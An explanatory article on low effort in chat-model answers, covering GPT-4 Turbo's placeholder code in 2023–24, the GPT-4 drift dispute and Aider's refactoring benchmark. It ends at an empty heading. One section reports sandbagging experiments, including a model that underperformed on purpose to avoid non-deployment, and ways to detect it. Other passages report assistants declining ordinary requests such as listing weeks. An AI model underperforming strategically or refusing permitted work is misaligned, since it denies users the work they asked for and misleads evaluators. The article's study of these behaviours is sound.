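# Low effort in chat model answers, and what it means for benchmark scores

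## What low effort means in a chat model

A chat model is a language model trained to answer messages, and it sometimes does less work than a message asked for. This is easiest to see in code. For example, a user asks for a complete function that reads a file of orders, checks each one and writes a report. The reply opens the file and starts a loop, but in place of the checks it has only a placeholder comment such as "add validation logic here", so the user still has to write them.

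Complaints of this kind reached the press in late 2023. Matsakis (2023), in *Has ChatGPT really gotten ‘lazy’?*, reported that the startup founder Matthew Wensing had asked OpenAI's GPT-4 for roughly 50 lines of code and received a few examples to use as a template for writing the rest himself. Users called this laziness, but "low effort" is a safer term because "laziness" suggests a motive, and a half-written function is not evidence of one.

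### How a chat model ends an answer

A chat model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible token, and the surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The answer ends when the software picks a token that serves as a stop marker, or when the text reaches a token limit. No separate step compares the text with the request.

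A chat model predicts when to stop just as it predicts each word, so small changes in the probability of stopping add up over a long answer. Suppose a user wants a list of twenty items, and after each item the stop marker has a 1% chance of coming next. The list reaches its twentieth item about 83% of the time (0.99 to the power 19). At a 5% chance per item, it does so about 38% of the time. Real models do not stop at a constant rate, but the example illustrates how a modest increase in the chance of stopping could produce many unfinished lists.

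A model's answers to the same prompt can vary because of how the software picks each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely ones. With sampling, one prompt can produce a full function on the first attempt and a placeholder on the second, so a single short answer is weak evidence about the model.

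Models learn in training where an answer should end. A base model, which has learned only to continue text, often ends in the wrong place. In one example from *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026), a prompt described a student's problem and asked for an original solution, but the base version of Llama 3.1 8B added one more question to the problem and stopped. Coding prompts that ended with the closing marks of a code block often got an empty answer, probably because those marks usually end a document in the training text. The researchers deleted the marks so that the models would write code.

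Developers turn a base model into a chat model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on example conversations and on people's ratings of competing answers. Both teach the model what a finished answer looks like, including its length and format. Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, suggest that raters marked down long-winded answers, so models learned to be brief even when asked for long answers. They did not examine any training data, and they cite work in which ratings led models to pad their answers instead.

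Even after fine-tuning, the layout of a conversation can affect where a model stops. *Stop reasons and fallback*, Anthropic's page for developers who use its Claude models, describes empty answers after tool calls (requests by the model for outside software to run something). This usually happens because the developer adds text after each tool result. The history then shows the user speaking after every result, and Claude ends its turn to follow that pattern. Developers can fix this by sending the result without extra text.

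Developers can also change the amount of work directly. They can request brevity or exhaustive detail in the system prompt, the instructions that the developer or product places before the user's message. They can also use an effort setting, a parameter that tells a reasoning model how much to think before and while answering. Anthropic's *Effort* describes five levels, from "low" to "max", and warns that in long agent prompts Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to stop early or skip a check at "low". On Claude Opus 5, lowering the setting reduces thinking but does not reliably shorten the visible reply.

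Claude Opus 5 defaults to "high" effort and Claude Opus 5.5 to "medium", so a developer who switches from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 without setting the level lowers it by one. People who use the Claude app can pick the level from a menu, where Anthropic notes that higher levels give more thorough responses and use up their allowance faster.

### Low effort as a comparison

A chat model's answer shows low effort when it does less of the requested work than the same model does under another prompt, format or setting. Identifying low effort therefore requires comparing two answers from one model. Ma and Liu asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for a 1,000-word essay and got 326 words. When they added a system instruction to be as detailed and exhaustive as possible, they got 988. On the same kind of request, a reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek went from 130 words to 712.

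The exhaustive condition also raised the temperature from 0 to about 0.7, and the results list one word count per condition, so some of the gap may come from the change in sampling or from chance. The instruction probably accounts for most of the threefold difference, but the experiment does not isolate its effect.

Ma and Liu use a different test for laziness. They flag an answer that falls well short of the requested length and misses at least one explicit requirement. When a prompt asked for eight to ten challenges in AI alignment, GPT-4o listed five, and they counted the answer as lazy. Yet GPT-4o wrote 269 words when instructed to be exhaustive and 299 without that instruction. Measured by length, it did no more work with the instruction, so this pair of answers does not establish low effort. Few people would doubt that GPT-4o can list eight challenges, and another prompt would presumably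 show it, but someone has to run that prompt. Comparing an answer only with the request cannot distinguish a model that stopped short from one that could not do more.

The comparison rests on a distinction between capability, which is what a model can do under the best conditions anyone has found for it, and propensity, which is what it tends to do under given conditions. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) puts this informally in almost the same words, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that some failures come from propensities that distort a model's decisions, not from insufficient capability. Matsakis made the same distinction in December 2023, when she wrote that ChatGPT could still do the work but that people's prompts no longer got the same results. Ma and Liu contrast what a model can do with what it "chooses to do", but word counts can't show that a model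 chooses, so "tends to do" is more accurate.

A model's propensities depend on its setting. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* relies on this when it uses system prompts to push a model along a scale from −3 to +3 and then estimates its position. A tendency to give short answers would similarly be strong under one system prompt and weak under another.

Elicitation means bringing out a model's capability through prompts, tools, settings and repeated attempts. A capability measurement reflects only the best conditions found so far, so it is a lower bound that better elicitation may raise. Anthropic advises developers to use the "max" effort level of Claude Fable 5.2 only for measuring the model's peak performance and for rare tasks where time and cost do not matter. It adds that the gain over the next level down is often small.

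### Inability, refusal and cut-offs

Some answers are short or incomplete because the model can't do the task, not because of low effort. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes users who asked for a web scraper, a program that extracts data from a web page. The code needed the names of elements on the live page, and the model had no internet access. It sometimes invented names and noted that the real ones would depend on the site. The result looks much like a placeholder, but no rewording of the request could have supplied the real names. A browsing tool might have, so any claim about capability has to state which tools the model had.

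Refusals on policy grounds are usually explicit. In the April 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) asks for refusals of about one sentence, with a brief apology and a statement that the assistant can't help. But a reply that includes "I can't" isn't necessarily a policy refusal. In one of the document's examples of bad behaviour, a user requests a list of every week between two dates, and the assistant replies that it can't generate an exhaustive list and sends the user to a date calculator. No policy forbids listing weeks, and the answer OpenAI recommends lists them.

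Cut-offs happen when an answer reaches its token limit. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting errors in model output, limited each answer to 7,168 tokens. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrote the most, reached the limit in 12.3% of its answers, and the other models did so in under 1%. Gemini's rate was 26.1% for tasks in the programming language Go and 2.2% for shell scripts, probably because it writes two to three times as much in wordy languages.

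An example in OpenAI's Model Spec shows the difference between these cases. A user asks the assistant to rename all the variables in a file that is too long for a 1,024-token reply. OpenAI wants the assistant to explain the limit, rename the variables in the first part and offer to continue. It lists three faulty replies: one runs out of tokens in the middle of a line, one declines the task as too long, and one abbreviates parts of the file and leaves the user to fill them in. Only the third is low effort in the sense of the opening example. OpenAI's general guideline is to prefer "an immediately usable artifact", such as code that runs, to a partial one.

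Every successful response from Claude includes a code for why it ended. Anthropic uses separate codes for reaching a token limit, filling the context window (the maximum text the model can handle at once), refusing, and finishing naturally. These codes can rule out a cut-off, but a function with a placeholder in the middle gets the same code as a complete one, so someone has to read or run the output to find low effort.

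### Sandbagging and the word "strategic"

Of the behaviors that resemble low effort, sandbagging matters most for AI safety. Van der Weij and colleagues introduced the term for language models in 2024, and *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) gives their definition as "strategic underperformance during evaluation". Without the word "strategic", the definition would cover every case of low effort on a test. Sandbagging differs from low effort in its purpose. Output is strategic when the model produces it to influence how people judge, train or use the model, and non-strategic otherwise. Both can vary with the prompt, so dependence on context does not distinguish them.

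Experiments show what evidence of deliberate underperformance might look like. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on scheming in AI systems, describes one in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half the questions correctly. The model did worse than it did without that condition, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. The paper that coined the term used a more direct method, a system prompt telling the model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* distinguishes suppression that developers introduce on purpose from suppression that emerges from a model's own learned objectives. Instructing a model to fail selectively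 can show that such failure is possible, but this is a weaker finding than observing a model do so without instruction.

Scores alone can occasionally reveal sandbagging. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a test that clinicians use to detect feigned memory loss and similar complaints. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a person who knows nothing scores about 25%, so a person who scores well below that must know the right answers to avoid them. The method has limits with language models, because the small models in that study, when prompted to underperform, shifted towards certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct option. It also has no obvious counterpart for open-ended requests such as writing a function, which have no chance rate. Judging whether the documented cases of low effort were strategic therefore requires other evidence about their causes.

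### Splitting a pass rate

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading them, and its usual result is a pass rate. Low effort lowers that number in a way that simple arithmetic can separate from error. Let N be the number of tasks, A the number that the model fully attempted and P the number it passed. Then P/N = (A/N) × (P/A), or in words:

pass rate = share of tasks fully attempted × share correct among those

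The identity holds if an unfinished attempt cannot pass. That is a fair assumption when the grader runs the code, but less fair when the grader gives partial credit.

On a benchmark of 100 tasks, a model that fully attempts 50 and gets 80% of those right would score 40%, the same as a model that attempts all 100 and gets 40% right. A prompt that discourages placeholders could greatly improve the first model's score by getting it to finish the other 50 tasks, but it wouldn't help the second model in this way because that model already attempts every task.

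How much the model could do is uncertain. If the 50 unfinished tasks were as easy for it as the 50 it completed, full attempts would raise its score to 80%. If it had left the hardest ones unfinished, the gain would be smaller. With its 40 passes and 10 honest failures unchanged, fully attempting the other 50 tasks would give it a score between 40% and 90%. Only a new run with better elicitation can narrow that range.

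Measuring the attempted share requires inspecting the output, as the developer of the coding tool Aider did by counting placeholder comments across 89 refactoring tasks. The share can be low even for a diligent model when a request has many parts. Ma and Liu calculate that a model with a 90% chance of satisfying each instruction would satisfy all five of five instructions 59% of the time and all ten of ten 35% of the time. They cite a measured rate of about 15% for GPT-4o on ten instructions, which is what we would expect if the model satisfied each one about 83% of the time and failures were independent.

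## GPT-4 Turbo's unfinished answers, November 2023 to early 2024

The best-known wave of complaints about low effort followed the release of GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of OpenAI's GPT-4. OpenAI launched a preview on 6 November 2023, which developers could use through its API as gpt-4-1106-preview. Input tokens cost a third as much as GPT-4's, and output tokens half as much. OpenAI claimed better results on tasks that require "the careful following of instructions", such as always answering in XML, but a model can follow a format perfectly and still leave much of the work undone.

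### The complaints

By the last week of November, ChatGPT users were posting examples of unfinished work on X. The Daily Dot's *Dawg it won't listen* quoted a list of complaints from one of them, Rohit Krishnan. He wrote that ChatGPT had declined to convert a file because it was too long, and that when he asked for a table it gave him the first three lines. According to Digital Trends, he had received detailed answers before.

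Matthew Wensing, the founder who got a template instead of his 50 lines of code, also asked for a list of all the weeks between 27 November 2023 and 5 May 2024. ChatGPT estimated that there were 24 (there are 23), said it couldn't generate an exhaustive list, and suggested a date calculator. When Wensing gave it an example of the format, it wrote the list. This is a fairly clear case of low effort, because the same product did the work when prompted differently. OpenAI's Model Spec later included almost the same exchange as an example of bad behaviour.

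Nick Dobos, an app developer, asked ChatGPT for the game Pong in SwiftUI, Apple's framework for building app interfaces. The code contained placeholders and to-do comments, even after he told ChatGPT to leave them out. He guessed that the model was trying to fit the whole program into one message, and wrote that he would rather have the answer cut off. His preference makes sense because he could continue an answer past the token limit with one click, a feature ChatGPT had offered since May 2023, but he had to write the code missing from the placeholders himself.

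Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, reran some of his requests from July and compared the results. He found that GPT-4 could still identify the fix for his code but explained it to him instead of making it. He called his testing anecdotal, but the July results give it a baseline that a single bad answer lacks. GPT-4 Turbo came out after July, so the comparison probably covers two models as well as any changes to ChatGPT itself.

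These reports show that the behaviour occurred but not how often, because people rarely post ordinary answers. Some users blamed the prompts. One Reddit user argued that the November version followed instructions so closely that it needed explicit directions, and he recommended building a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT with standing instructions. Another replied that he had built about six with detailed instructions, which ChatGPT still regularly ignored.

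### OpenAI's statements in December

Will DePue, a researcher at OpenAI, was collecting examples of the problem on X by 27 November. Matsakis reported on 1 December that two OpenAI employees had publicly blamed a known software bug for some cases. She also raised the suspicion that OpenAI benefited from shorter answers because they cost less to produce, but wrote that there was no evidence of a deliberate strategy.

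On 8 December, OpenAI (2023) acknowledged the feedback about GPT-4 "getting lazier" through ChatGPT's account on X. It wrote, "we haven't updated the model since Nov 11th, and this certainly isn't intentional". It also said that model behaviour can be unpredictable and that it was looking into a fix.

Several users replied by asking how a model could change if nobody had changed it. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. If they stay fixed, the same input produces the same probabilities for the next token. Sampling makes individual answers differ, but it can't produce a lasting decline.

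OpenAI answered in a second post the same day, which Search Engine Roundtable (2023) reproduced. OpenAI wrote that it had not meant that the model had somehow changed itself. Differences between models can be subtle, so "only a subset of prompts may be degraded", and customers and employees may take a long time to notice. On this account, answers to some prompts had been worse since the last update, and people were only now noticing. TechRadar's *OpenAI confirms ChatGPT has been getting ‘lazier’* misread the first post and reported that the lack of updates was the cause, but a month without updates would not make a model with fixed weights worse at finishing a function.

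On 9 December OpenAI described how it tests a new model. It runs offline evaluations, which don't involve live users, and online A/B tests, which compare results from users given different versions. It then decides whether the new model is an improvement "for real users". A developer could follow this method and still release a model that is worse at long tasks. Suppose that a new version improves 98% of conversations by 1 point on a quality scale and worsens the other 2% by 20 points. The average rises by about 0.6 points, so the new version passes, but the people who depend on that 2% find it much worse.

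OpenAI also said that training chat models "is not a clean industrial process", in a remark quoted by CIO Dive. Two training runs on the same data can produce models that differ noticeably in writing style, refusal behaviour and test scores, so a model could become less thorough without anyone at OpenAI intending it. OpenAI was describing training in general and did not claim that this explained GPT-4 Turbo's unfinished answers.

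### The January 2024 release

OpenAI announced the first remedy on 25 January 2024 in *New embedding models and API updates* (2024). It released gpt-4-0125-preview, which it said "completes tasks like code generation more thoroughly" than the previous preview. The new model was intended to reduce cases of "laziness", which OpenAI defined as the model not completing a task. The announcement gave benchmark scores for two new embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search, but no figures for laziness. The developer of Aider tested both previews, providing independent evidence on whether the new one wrote fewer placeholders.

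On 4 February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, returned to the subject, joking on X that GPT-4 had made a slow start on its new year's resolutions but "should now be much less lazy ..." He did not say what had changed. Fortune (2024) linked his remark to a software update, while Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will be 'much less lazy' in future* (2024) described the fix as not obvious. Perhaps ChatGPT had by then received the January model or a relative of it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* don't settle the question, because they have no entry between 10 January and 13 February. They also have no entry for 11 November, the date of the update OpenAI had mentioned.

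OpenAI does not appear to have published a cause for the unfinished answers, though it has explained other failures. When ChatGPT produced nonsense for some users on 20 February 2024, OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traced the fault to an optimization that gave incorrect results on certain configurations of graphics chips. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed a later model's excessive flattery to too much weight on short-term user feedback. Low effort may have been harder to trace, or OpenAI may have considered the matter closed once the new model was out.

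### Why complaints could rise while the model stayed the same

Users may have seen more unfinished answers because more people were using the new model each week. Suppose that GPT-4 Turbo leaves 10% of coding requests unfinished and the older GPT-4 leaves 2%. If GPT-4 Turbo's share of requests rises from 10% to 70%, the share of unfinished answers rises from 2.8% to 7.6%, although neither model has changed. OpenAI reported in January that over 70% of requests from its GPT-4 API customers had moved to GPT-4 Turbo since its release.

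That figure covers developers, but the named complaints came from ChatGPT, where the model's arrival date is less certain. The Decoder's *OpenAI announces GPT-4 Turbo, assistants, and new API features* reported that the model was available directly in ChatGPT at launch, but OODA Loop reported that OpenAI had yet to release it for general use. A gradual rollout would reconcile the two reports and also explain the growing complaints, but OpenAI published no schedule to confirm it.

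ChatGPT's system prompt may also have changed. OpenAI can rewrite the prompt without changing the model's weights, so its statement that it had not updated the model would still be true. Mollick suggested a prompt change and overloaded servers as possible causes, and noted that ChatGPT's mobile app already used a prompt style that produced shorter answers. That autumn, OpenAI also merged tools that ChatGPT Plus subscribers had previously chosen one at a time, such as web browsing and image generation, into a single GPT-4 mode. The merged mode presumably needed longer instructions to cover all the tools. Krishnan complained that ChatGPT used the image generator when he had asked for the code tool, the kind of error such a merger could cause.

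However, the system prompt can't be the whole explanation. In January, OpenAI released a new model as a fix in the API, where developers write their own system prompts, and compared it with the previous preview in the same setting. So OpenAI evidently thought that at least part of the problem was in the model.

Users may also have become better at noticing flaws. In July 2023 Peter Welinder, then a vice president at OpenAI, had suggested that answers can seem to get worse to heavy users even when the model is improving. Willison (2023), a software developer who writes about language models, thought it more likely that people were seeing more flaws because the novelty had worn off. In June a Reddit user had already asked whether GPT-4 was becoming lazy, and another had replied, "Oh hey it's this post again". By December, "lazy" was a familiar complaint, and users who got placeholders had threads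 where they could post them. Greater attention can increase the number of complaints, but it doesn't explain why Wensing got a refusal and then a full list from the same product, or why OpenAI would release a model that finishes more of its tasks.

The most likely explanation combines these factors. GPT-4 Turbo probably left more long tasks unfinished from the start, and complaints grew as more people used it and learned what to look for. A changed system prompt may have made things worse, but the evidence for it is circumstantial. Only 16 days separate the update of 11 November from DePue's request for examples, which leaves less to explain. Complaints had begun in November, so the December date that some users blamed does not explain how they started.

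### The dispute of July 2023

There had been a similar argument about GPT-4 that summer, and that time researchers had measurements. OpenAI had updated the model from its March version to its June version, and some users complained of a decline, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*. In July, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the two versions on identical prompts. This was possible because OpenAI keeps dated copies of its models, called snapshots, available to developers for a time.

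In one coding test, they gave each version 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and sent each answer unedited to the site's automatic judge. The judge accepted 52% of the March version's answers and 10% of the June version's. News reports presented the study as evidence that GPT-4 had become worse.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that the study had measured formatting. The June version put its code between marks that chat windows use to display code neatly, and the judge rejected the marks as invalid Python. The study's first edition did not test whether the code itself was correct. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguished capability from behaviour. On their account, models acquire capabilities in expensive initial training, which developers never repeat, while cheap and frequent fine-tuning changes how the models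 respond to a given prompt.

A later revision of the paper confirms the point about code. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the judge accepted 70% of the June version's answers, compared with 52% of the March version's. The table gives GPT-4's scores from that revision.

| Test | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Code accepted as written | 52% | 10% |
| Code accepted after removing extra text | 52% | 70% |
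| Prime or composite number, with a request to reason step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting happy numbers, with the same request | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Counting happy numbers, without it | 27.0% | 32.0% |

The rise from 52% to 70% is nine problems out of 50, so some of it may be chance, but nothing in the code test suggests a lost capability. The test doesn't suggest low effort either, since the June answers were about 20% longer. The pass rate split because a strict grader had failed complete attempts. Formatting could also favour the June version. On a test where GPT-4 searched Wikipedia to answer questions, its score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, partly because the March version often wrote its answers in a form that the surrounding software couldn't read.

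The reply was also largely right about prime numbers. The first edition tested GPT-4 only on primes, and its accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Narayanan and Kapoor ran the same test on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. They found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", so a test made only of primes favored the March version. They also noticed that the March version would list the divisors it needed to check and then give a result without doing the divisions.

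The revised test has equal numbers of primes and composites, and the March version still leads by 33 points. The choice of composites probably explains much of that lead. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95% of which have a factor below 30. Many are even or end in 5, and the March version could dismiss such numbers correctly. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded every number with a factor below 30. The March version therefore seems to have been good at easy composites but poor at hard ones, which is a real but modest advantage over the June version.

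The happy number results are harder to explain away, and the reply did not cover them because they were not in the edition it addressed. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 becomes 1 + 9 = 10, which becomes 1. Each question asked how many happy numbers a short interval contained, and the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The March version's answers averaged 2,163 characters and the June version's averaged 10, which is little more than the number itself. Without the request to reason, the two versions scored about the same. The request raised the March version's score by 57 points but the June version's by only 3, because the June version mostly left the steps out.

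The happy-number result, which news coverage largely overlooked, is the closest parallel to the November complaints. A newer version skipped work that the prompt had asked for, and its answers suffered. This doesn't establish a lost capability, because another prompt might have brought the working back. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced the missing reasoning on the prime test and summed up their view in an October 2023 presentation as "slightly different prompts needed to elicit capability" (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023). That is plausible for the happy numbers too, but neither side published a prompt that restored the March score. The reply's verdict, "No evidence of capability degradation", accurately describes the evidence on code and primes, but the question stayed open for the happy numbers.

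Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that users' prompts and software can stop working whether a model has lost an ability or only changed its behavior. They and Chen's team agreed that the study was not evidence that OpenAI had deliberately degraded its models. Zou told CIO Dive in December that the reports of laziness resembled the changes his team had found in July. Developers could test GPT-4 Turbo the same way, by giving it and an older snapshot the same tasks. Aider's developer did this with his 89 refactoring tasks.

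## Aider's test of placeholder code in 89 refactoring tasks

Aider is an open-source command-line program that lets a chat model edit a programmer's files. Its developer, Paul Gauthier, had been scoring models on 133 Python exercises from the teaching site Exercism. Most need only a few dozen lines of code, and GPT-4 Turbo usually left placeholders in just two or three. Those had the most code and involved refactoring, which means reorganizing code without changing what it does. So Gauthier built a test of longer refactoring tasks. He published it in December 2023 in Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*, with scores for two ways of asking a model to write its edits.

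### How the test works

Gauthier wrote a script that searched nine popular open-source Python projects for methods, which are functions that belong to a class. The script used Python's own parser, which turns a program into a syntax tree with a node for each element. The line `total = price * count`, for example, produces nodes for the assignment, the multiplication and each of the three names. The script looked for methods with 100 to 250 or more nodes, in classes with at least twice as much code as the method. It kept only methods that never use `self`, the variable through which a method reaches the rest of its object, so a programmer could move them out of their classes without rewriting them.

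The script found 89 files, and each became one task. In one task, the model has to turn the method `_set_csrf_cookie` of the class `CsrfViewMiddleware` into a standalone function with the same name and update the calls to it. The prompt contains the whole method, so the task is close to cutting and pasting, and a missing function body is unlikely to reflect a lack of programming skill. But the model has to write out a long stretch of code, and GPT-4 Turbo tended to write a comment such as "include original method body" instead.

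A task counts as passed if the edited file meets four conditions:

1. The file is valid Python. Edits that land in the wrong place often break this rule.
2. The method now exists as a top-level function, outside any class.
3. The new function has about as many nodes as the original method.
4. The class still exists and has shrunk by about that number of nodes.

Counting nodes catches placeholders because Python's parser discards comments. Suppose a method has 200 nodes, and the model copies the first half and then adds the comment "rest of the method here". The file may still be valid Python, and the function has the right name, but it has only about 100 nodes, so it fails. Counting lines or characters would be less reliable, since a long comment adds to both. If the model replaces the entire body with a comment, the file doesn't parse, because Python requires at least one statement in every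 function. The fourth condition catches a model that leaves the old method in place or deletes other parts of the class.

Gauthier calls this a basic sanity check, not a rigorous test. It doesn't run the code, and it can miss errors. Changing `<` to `>` leaves the number of nodes the same, and a copy that lacks one short line can pass because the counts only have to match approximately. None of the four conditions covers the calls the model was supposed to update, so a program could pass and then crash on first use. The test can also be too strict, because a model that simplified the method while moving it might fail for having too few nodes.

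These gaps matter little for finding large omissions. Gauthier reports that the scores correlate well with other signs of laziness, such as new comments that contain "…", though he gives no figure for the correlation. The results can't show how often ordinary users got placeholder code, because he chose the tasks to provoke it.

### Two ways to write an edit

Aider doesn't normally ask a model to reprint a whole file. It asks for edits in a fixed format and applies them itself. Its existing format was the search/replace block, in which the model writes the lines to find and then the lines to put in their place. Gauthier's alternative was the unified diff, which programmers know from the version-control tool git:

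```diff
@@ ... @@
 def total(prices):
-    return sum(prices)
+    return round(sum(prices), 2)
```

In the diff, a line that starts with a space stays, a line that starts with a minus sign is removed, and a line that starts with a plus sign is added. The top line usually gives line numbers, but GPT-4 handled those badly, so Aider tells the model to leave them out. Aider then treats the diff as a search and replace. In this example, it looks for the first and second lines of code and replaces them with the first and third. The two formats therefore carry the same information, and Aider processes them in much the same way.

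Other changes came with the new format. Aider's system prompt includes an instruction to write "high level" diffs, which replace a whole function or a large block instead of scattered lines. Without this instruction, editing errors rose by 30 to 50%. Aider also tries to repair diffs that don't match the file, for example by allowing for different indentation or breaking a large edit into smaller ones. When Gauthier switched these repairs off, editing errors on the Exercism exercises rose ninefold. Comparing Aider's old and new formats therefore also compares their prompts and software.

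### The first scores

With search/replace blocks, the November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo model (gpt-4-1106-preview) passed 20% of the tasks (about 18) and wrote placeholder comments in 12 tasks. With unified diffs, it passed 61% (about 54) and wrote placeholder comments in 4. The rise in passes is far too large to be chance, but the fall in placeholder comments is less certain because the counts are small.

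The older GPT-4 of June 2023 improved almost as much, from 26% to 59%. It could not have scored above 72%, because 28% of the files were too large for its context window of about 8,000 tokens. With unified diffs, it passed about 82% of the tasks whose files fitted. All the files fitted in GPT-4 Turbo's context window, yet it scored lower than the June model when both used search/replace blocks. That fits the complaints that the new model did less than the old one, although the gap is only about five tasks.

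### Fewer omissions or fewer failed edits

Unified diffs could have raised the scores by making the model leave out less code or by making more of its edits apply correctly. The earlier formula, pass rate = share of tasks fully attempted × share correct among those, gives a rough estimate of each effect if we count tasks with a placeholder comment as not fully attempted. With search/replace blocks, GPT-4 Turbo then fully attempted 77 of the 89 tasks (87%) and got about 18 of those right (23%). With unified diffs, it fully attempted 85 (96%) and got about 54 of those right (64%).

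The score would have risen from 20% to about 22% if only the number of tasks with placeholder comments had changed, and to about 55% if only the share correct among the remaining tasks had changed. Most of the gain therefore came from tasks in which the model left no placeholder comment either way. Gauthier's "3X less lazy" describes the drop from 12 tasks with placeholder comments to 4, though the score also happened to triple.

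This calculation probably understates omission. If a model drops code without leaving a comment, the task fails the node count but is not among the 12. Omission can also prevent Aider from applying an edit. To replace a passage, the model must first copy the old version, and GPT-4 often skipped comments, blank lines or code that it did not intend to change, so Aider couldn't find the passage in the file. Gauthier did not report how many tasks failed each of the four conditions, so the split between omitted code and failed edits is uncertain.

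### Why the format might matter

Gauthier suggests that a model writing a unified diff behaves as if it were producing "textual data intended to be read by a program" and not talking to a person. Because programs that apply diffs are rigid, he thinks this association encourages the model to be rigorous and leave fewer informal instructions in comments. His experiments did not test this hypothesis separately.

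Programs also read search/replace blocks and the JSON that models write to call a function, which is a difficulty for the idea that GPT-4 Turbo writes less placeholder code when a program will read its output. Gauthier found that GPT-4 Turbo edited code worse in JSON, but he attributes that to the extra quotation marks and backslashes that JSON requires, so the JSON result is weak evidence for or against the idea.

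A related explanation is that models learn from their training data to write diffs in full. Git produces diffs mechanically, so the diffs in training data nearly always contain every changed line, while tutorials and forum answers often abbreviate code. Gauthier advises choosing a format that the model already knows, and familiarity would explain the improvement even if the model had no sense of who is reading. Separating the two explanations would require testing a format that is strict and easy to write but rare in training data.

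### A prompt about blindness, missing hands and a $2000 tip

Gauthier also tried a remedy that users were sharing at the time, a prompt saying that the user was blind, had no hands, would tip $2000 and suffered from "truncated code trauma". Scores fell with both search/replace blocks and unified diffs.

Gauthier combined all four appeals, so the result does not show which ones did harm or whether any might have helped alone. The score also depends on more than effort, since a prompt could make the model write longer answers but less accurate edits, and so lower its score. But the test counts against the claim that such appeals fix placeholder code, because it measured that problem on the model that had made the appeals popular. Unified diffs, the new format, beat the many other approaches Gauthier tried, including prompts about being tireless and diligent, by a wide margin.

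### The January and April 2024 models

OpenAI released gpt-4-0125-preview in January 2024, describing it as more thorough than its predecessor, and Gauthier ran the same tasks on it. He reported in Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* that the new model scored worse than the November model with unified diffs. With search/replace blocks it scored better than the November model, but still below what either model scored with unified diffs. Which model was lazier therefore depended on the format, and OpenAI's description may well hold for ordinary chat, where the model uses neither format.

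In Aider's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* (2024), Gauthier reported that the model, which OpenAI released in April 2024, scored 34% on the refactoring tasks. He called it the laziest of the GPT-4 Turbo models "by a significant margin". It scored 62% on the 133 short exercises, against 63 to 66% for the other GPT-4 models, though he thought the gap with the June 2023 model was probably not statistically significant. The weakness was clear only when the model had to write long stretches of code. Aider kept the November model as its default.

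Aider's *Refactoring leaderboard*, last updated in April 2025, gives results for these models and several later ones on the same 89 tasks. It also gives the share of tasks in which each model followed the edit format. The table shows a selection.

| Model | Edit format | Tasks completed | Correct edit format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | Unified diff | 50.6% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | Unified diff | 33.7% | 47.2% |
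| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | Unified diff | 34.1% | 30.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | Search/replace | 21.4% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Search/replace variant | 49.4% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Search/replace | 49.4% | 89.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | Search/replace | 92.1% | 91.0% |

The November model scores 50.6% on the leaderboard, compared with 61% in the original post. Gauthier does not explain the difference of about nine tasks. Changes to Aider between the two runs or the randomness of sampling could account for it. The January and April models score almost the same on the leaderboard, so it doesn't support the "significant margin" between them.

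A model can complete more tasks than it formats correctly, probably because Aider asks for a corrected edit when one fails. Comparing the two columns helps separate omitted code from failed edits. For the April model, unified diffs raised the share of correctly formatted tasks from 6.8% to 30.7% and the share of completed tasks by about 13 points. This suggests that much of the benefit came from Aider being able to apply more of the model's edits.

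The January model followed the format more often than the November model but completed 15 fewer tasks, so formatting errors can't explain its lower score. The most likely cause is that it omitted more code, which would justify Gauthier's word "lazier", but the leaderboard doesn't include a count of placeholder comments to confirm this.

Gemini 1.5 Pro and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o both completed 49.4% of the tasks, but that score alone reveals little about why they failed the rest. Gemini rarely kept to the format, whereas GPT-4o did so in nine out of ten tasks. In at least 36 tasks, GPT-4o's edits were well formed but the result was wrong because it omitted code, made copying mistakes or changed the wrong part of the file.

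The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 64.0% of the tasks and the October version 92.1%, using the same kind of search/replace block that GPT-4 Turbo had used when it completed 20%. Leaving out a large part of the method fails the node count, so the October version could have done this in at most 8% of the tasks.

### Placeholder code since 2025

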